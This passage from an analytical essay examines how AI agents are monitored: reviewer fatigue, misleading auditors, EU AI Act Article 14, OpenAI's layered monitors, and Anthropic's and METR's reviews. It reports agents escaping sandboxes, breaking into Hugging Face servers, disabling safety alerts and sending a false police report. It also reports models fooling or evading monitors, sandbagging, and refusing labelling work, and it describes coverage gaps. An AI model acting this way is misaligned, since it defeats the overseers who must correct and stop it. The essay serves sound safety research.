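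The reviewer can also miss dangerous actions that the classifier flags. Someone who has dismissed 48 false alerts in a row may dismiss the next alert even if it is genuine. If fatigue makes the reviewer miss half of the genuine alerts, the system stops about 4 of the 10 dangerous actions, although the classifier flagged 8.

Security teams already have this problem with network intrusion alerts. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Their opinion article takes these figures from other sources, and burnout also has causes other than alerts.

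They recommend monitoring an agent more heavily where mistakes would do more harm. The formula shows why this could help. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, which other companies' software uses, appear irreversible. In the example, that would be 800 actions. If half of the dangerous actions were among them, a reviewer who saw alerts only for irreversible actions would get about 4 genuine alerts and 3 false ones. The real number of false alerts would probably be higher, because harmless but irreversible actions tend to look alarming. Software would also have to handle the other five dangerous actions without the reviewer.

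Anthropic instead reduces the load by sending the classifier's reason for blocking an action back to the agent, which then looks for a safer approach. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An audit stream could likewise send its objections to the task stream first, and to a person only if the objections continued. This works well for an overeager agent that accepts correction, but the person might never hear of a single blocked attempt to delete the only backup, which would be worth knowing about.

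### The fluent but empty auditor

An audit stream can also mislead an overseer by giving false reassurance. If it wrote "checking the path", "permissions look right" and "no problems found" beside both good and bad commands, it would look careful, and the overseer might check the commands less.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who built a clearer interface for reviewing the browser agent's finished work. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each one to the evidence, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using this interface for four tasks and the ordinary record for another four. Half of the answers were wrong.

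The researchers wrote the marks by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. An audit stream would behave the same way if it shared the task stream's mistakes and presented its verdicts neatly.

Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271 for the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Judging by the averages in the paper, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain didn't come from catching more errors. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the ordinary record to 4.8 with the new interface, on a seven-point scale.

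With 12 participants, the size of that rise is very uncertain, but their explanations make a rise believable. Some accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan and its list of requirements seemed reasonable. A reasonable plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. An audit stream that comments mostly on the plan would encourage the same mistake.

Anthropic has a similar worry about software that reads an agent's explanations. It removes Claude's messages from the record before the classifier sees it, because Claude might write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. When Anthropic left in both Claude's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, though it isn't clear how much of the decline came from the messages. A person could plausibly be persuaded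 in the same way, so an overseer should look at the command before reading the audit's opinion of it.

Planting faults, as proposed earlier, would expose a useless auditor. Software would have to intercept each planted command so that approving it did no harm. If 30 faults are planted and the auditor clears them all, it is probably nearly useless against faults of that type, because an auditor with even a 10% chance of catching each one would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time.

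This tests the auditor but doesn't show whether the audit helps the overseer, who might catch the faults without it. The developer should therefore hide the audit from a random half of the overseers and compare the share of planted faults each group stops. Suppose the overseers without the audit stop 55%. If those with it stop 70%, the audit is helping. If they also stop 55% but feel more certain, it has changed only their confidence. If they stop 40%, it is making them worse at stopping faults.

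It would also help to log how often overseers go ahead despite a warning, and how often they block something the auditor cleared. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer who never blocks cleared work may have an excellent auditor or may have stopped looking. Planted faults can distinguish the two. People's approval is good evidence that a request is safe if they approve 93% of ordinary requests and 20% of planted dangerous ones, but it is no evidence if they approve 93% of both.

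These tests may also keep overseers more alert, if the short-lived effect that Dissanayake and colleagues found after a visible failure is real. But a developer would have to vary the faults so that overseers didn't just learn to recognise the planted ones.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into this category, but a coding agent that frees up disk space usually would not.

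The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

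- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

An audit stream could help overseers notice anomalies and interpret the output, as long as its remarks were accurate and few enough to read. They wouldn't learn from it what the system can't do, because the auditor shares many of the system's gaps in knowledge. A provider would show those limits better by giving overseers measured miss rates and examples of faults the auditor failed to flag.

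The audit could make automation bias worse, since it gives overseers a second output to rely on. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and gives too little weight to design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support for that doubt. Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 51% of silent faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain part of the improvement. But their average confidence barely changed, and it stayed high when they missed a fault. People can know that they sometimes trust an agent too much and still not notice when they do.

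The law also does not specify how to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for this as a continuing challenge. A provider that tested overseers with planted faults, with and without the audit, would at least have direct evidence of how often they stop the system when they should.

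For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in areas such as law enforcement and border control. An audit stream could not replace either person, because the text requires natural persons.

An audit stream also can't stop an agent by itself. The provider has to connect the stop button to software that controls the agent's actions. Even then, stopping the agent partway through a task may make things worse. If it has deleted an old database and copied only half of the records into the new one, the safe course may be to finish the copy or restore the old version. An auditor could mark the points at which stopping would be safe, but a developer would still have to build and test the recovery procedure.

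## How AI companies monitor their agents in 2026

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn write that AI monitors, which developers often build from their own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside large AI companies. These monitors are meant to notice when an agent needs to be stopped. Monitoring is one safeguard among several, and it matters most when one of the others has failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside training for good behaviour, sandboxes (closed environments that are supposed to keep an agent away from outside systems) and software that blocks certain actions.

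### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic already uses a method fairly similar to the audit stream. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each of Claude's responses, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

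This takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and the results are still in its cache, whereas a separate monitor would have to process everything again. The assessor also becomes more capable whenever Claude does. Both advantages would apply to an audit stream.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they do not count misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations, which is presumably why the priority score is useful.

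The model assesses itself only after it responds, so the assessment can't be used to warn anyone about a command in the middle of a long response. Self-assessment is also mainly used to detect harmful requests from users. An audit stream would have to report misbehaviour that began with the model, and the risk that the model will be lenient with itself is more obvious there, so the 78% figure may not apply to audit streams.

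### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers of checks on the company's own agents, followed by human responders.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
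| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history and other relevant evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

The early layers of monitoring use little computation, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. The news outlet NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even if this causes false alarms. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. The technology news site Diario TI reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that the company does this because it is still working out whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

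A 5% sample will usually miss any single case, but it's a good way to estimate how many problems the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million records, and the reviewing model finds 40 real problems among the 50,000 in the sample. The probes have then missed about 800 problems in total, plus any that the reviewing model can't recognise either.

Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. The reviewing model has the same context the agent had when it acted, and it checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. In both cases, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room in its context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

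If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read transcripts from before the monitored agent's last summary, look up the purpose of a test, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for incidents that someone may need to stop, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person.

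Where OpenAI has turned on staff alerts, the most urgent typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all work. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour, and OpenAI limits alerts from other work or turns them off. It is developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

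These monitors run asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while they check its actions. The drawback is that an action may take effect before the check is complete. When a monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data, so that the model has no incentive to hide misbehaviour from the monitor.

### The July and September incidents

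In July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model got out of their sandbox during an internal test of hacking skills. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its credentials. OpenAI had not turned on its misbehaviour monitors for these tests, so it made no difference how well they could recognise an attack.

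OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team after a detection delay of about 30 minutes, measured from when the agents first left the sandbox. In the real attack, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the point when this alert would have arrived, so responders would have had time to act even if they had not read it until the next morning.

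OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already knew about, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the monitors may do better on it than on an attack that unfolds differently. OpenAI also tests them on simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but its post gives no detection rates. OpenAI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. It had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol, which explains part of the advantage.

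The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to work live. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing three minutes later. According to Business Today, the team could investigate during the run. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the containment.

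Eighteen minutes is quick for a process that ends with a person, but an agent running at 30 steps a second can write more than 32,000 tokens in that time. The case also came from frontier training, where OpenAI's alerts are most complete. We can't infer from one success how many incidents the monitors missed.

Whether 18 minutes is soon enough depends on how fast the harm spreads. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes an attack in which a Claude model infected 15 computers in 90 minutes through PyPI, a public library of Python software. If the infections were evenly spaced, a person who began looking after 18 minutes would have found three infected computers, instead of all 15 the next day, but would still have needed time to stop the attack.

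### Anthropic's review after the fact

Anthropic mostly reviews its agents' work afterwards. A comparison of three AI companies by Diario TI (2026) summarises the risk report Anthropic published in August, which covers data up to 15 July. An automated system reads transcripts of the company's internal use once the work is done. The monitors are weaker than the models they check. A separate monitor searches training data for cheating, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor.

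According to the report, most high-risk internal use takes place where the monitors cover it, but Anthropic gives no percentages. It reviews some of the remaining traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. If an incident leaves n transcripts, and the software samples each one independently, the chance that at least one reaches a monitor is

1 − 0.998ⁿ

If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of transcripts, its chance of seeing any part of an incident is 0.2% when the incident spans one transcript and 18% when it spans a hundred. The chance reaches 50% at about 346 transcripts, and the monitor would still have to recognise the problem. Sampling at this rate can reveal a widespread habit, but it will rarely catch a single serious incident.

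This sampled traffic included the break-ins at real organisations during Anthropic's hacking tests. According to Anthropic, Claude was working from instructions that described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Another incident went unnoticed for even longer. On 18 July, a Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic noticed on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal tests.

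Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million coding-agent tasks asynchronously, then built on it to make a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents. Most of the events that the company's monitoring flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not from an agent working against its users. Responders therefore can't assume that a model is hostile because it committed a real violation, but an overeager agent can do the same damage, such as deleting a backup.

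### What outside reviewers found

DeepMind proposes judging a monitoring system by its coverage, its ability to detect problems and its response time. A rough way to combine them is

share of incidents prevented = c × d × r

where c is the share of incidents that the monitors cover, d is the share of those that they detect, and r is the share of detected incidents that someone or something stops in time. With 90% coverage, 80% detection and half of the responses in time, the system prevents 36% of incidents. The numbers are invented, but they show how a good detector can still give modest protection.

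Outside reviewers have found problems with all three. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked with Redwood Research to probe OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found weaknesses that could delay or disable the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these and is still working on one. METR originally wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed them all, but corrected this on 29 October.

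The reviewers' findings apply to the system as it was on 21 July, before the expansion, and they did not evaluate the later changes. OpenAI could also redact anything it considered confidential. The review gives good reason to distrust a company's assumption that its monitors cover everything, but it can't show how well the current system works.

METR's David Rein ran a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. He found gaps in coverage and showed that very basic manipulation could fool some monitors. Anthropic closed one of the gaps within 24 hours. In October METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards. It criticised reduced coverage in some areas, weak protection against someone turning the monitoring off, and human review that came days late. If the risk is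 low because capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Coverage gaps can also last a long time because an unmonitored system raises no alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap Anthropic found in its own misuse filters. Staff read a selection of transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right.

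Anthropic and OpenAI are now giving outsiders more time. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its hacking incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which can get access to its monitoring systems where an assessment needs it. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

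These assessments are needed partly because the methods are new. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Computing, storage and privacy

Monitoring takes computing power, and thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company has shifted a lot of it to the new monitoring systems. The layered design reduces the amount needed. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's live classifiers for harmful content once added 23% to the computation, and that the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what looked risky.

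A detailed investigation is far more expensive. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the Hugging Face attack. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the material. That is about $300 per transcript. METR still warned that the models may have made errors it hadn't caught.

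Hall and Thompson also tested several models as auditors of agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough for tasks that require catching nearly every case. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, which makes them of little use as monitors for this kind of work.

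The text an agent writes takes up little storage. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second all day produces about 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 10 megabytes. But a useful record also includes every file, web page and tool result that the agent read, along with network logs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. They argue that keeping and processing the records would become impractical if the bank logged every reasoning step and every exchange with a tool or another agent. Other companies would also hold much of the data, and they don't share it.

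The bank's logs would contain identity documents and credit histories, so giving the overseer a complete record would put customers' privacy at risk. Srikumar and Nguyen want developers to decide in advance what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it.

OpenAI makes some concessions to privacy when it monitors customers' use of its most capable models. Unlike the internal monitor, the external one doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. Because a malicious user could be the one who receives the warning, this suits cases where the agent misbehaves better than cases where the user does. OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain a customer's data, which may leave the monitor with less context. The external monitor covers only part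 of the traffic.

An audit stream would add a new kind of sensitive record. It might include remarks such as "user may be lying about being a nurse", which would be unpleasant to read for a user who really is a nurse. A developer could keep only the remarks that lead to an alert, but would then have less evidence of what the auditor missed.

### Adding an audit stream to the pipeline

At the probe layer, an audit stream could help explain a score. A probe might flag 40 steps without indicating what is wrong, and a nearby remark in the stream about a backup would give the reviewing model a place to look. The stream couldn't replace the probe, which costs less to run and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

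Disagreement between a probe and the audit stream could also be informative. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and describes probes that detect it in real time. If such a probe fires while the audit stream stays empty, either the probe is wrong or the auditor has failed to report something that the network represents. A developer who counted these cases throughout training might notice the auditor becoming less candid.

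An audit stream would probably help most by calling in the reviewing model sooner. OpenAI wants checks at most 30 minutes apart, but an agent running at 30 steps a second takes 54,000 steps in that time. An audit stream could comment throughout, and software could call the reviewing model as soon as a serious remark appeared. The reviewing model would then judge whether the remark was right. The scheduled checks should continue even if the audit stream is silent, because silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

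The auditor's position inside the context is both a strength and a weakness. In one incident with Claude Mythos 5, according to noze, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. The reasoning apparently led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. METR had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

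An audit stream with access to every other stream would read this kind of persuasive reasoning. The developer could mask the thinking streams, but the instruction describing a simulation would still be in the input, and the same network would still write both the work and the audit. It is much easier to run a second external monitor that receives only the actions. The developer could then investigate when the two monitors' verdicts differ widely.

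At least one monitor should see the model's reasoning, because it often reveals intentions that the model's actions don't. But reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

The external reviewing model has another advantage during training because its flags don't affect what the agent does next, and OpenAI can choose not to change the reward in response to them. An audit stream would offer the same separation only if the task stream couldn't read it.

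The investigating agent could use timed remarks as an index, since 300 remarks are a much easier starting point than two million tokens of transcript. It would also have to check the stretches without remarks, or it would miss whatever the auditor didn't know to remark on. Each audit stream also follows only one agent. In July, an auditor might have remarked that its agent was reading an unauthorised message board, which would have been a very useful warning, but someone would still have had to combine the agents' records to work out how they coordinated.

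An audit stream is least useful for the layer that checks the transcript against outside evidence. When Claude believed it was in a simulation, a remark from the audit stream such as "these servers look real" might have helped, but only a network log could show whether its traffic was reaching the internet. A developer could feed that log to the model as an extra input stream, masked so that only the auditor could read it, but the auditor would still interpret the log with the same weights as the agent.

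An audit stream might improve coverage in one respect, because the model itself is able to write it. If the July agents had been trained to write one, they might have produced audit remarks even though OpenAI had not turned on its monitors. Someone would still have had to collect those remarks and connect them to an alert. Ordinary software would have to carry them, and that software needs protection from the agents too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

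An audit stream cannot provide a person to respond to its alerts. In the invented example above, improving detection from 80% to 90% would raise the share of incidents prevented from 36% to about 41%, while raising the share of timely responses from half to 90% would bring it to about 65%. An audit stream could make more responses timely by flagging faults earlier, provided that software pauses the agent or a person is available. But OpenAI already restricts its alerts because too many are false, and a stream that comments at every step could easily produce more false alerts.
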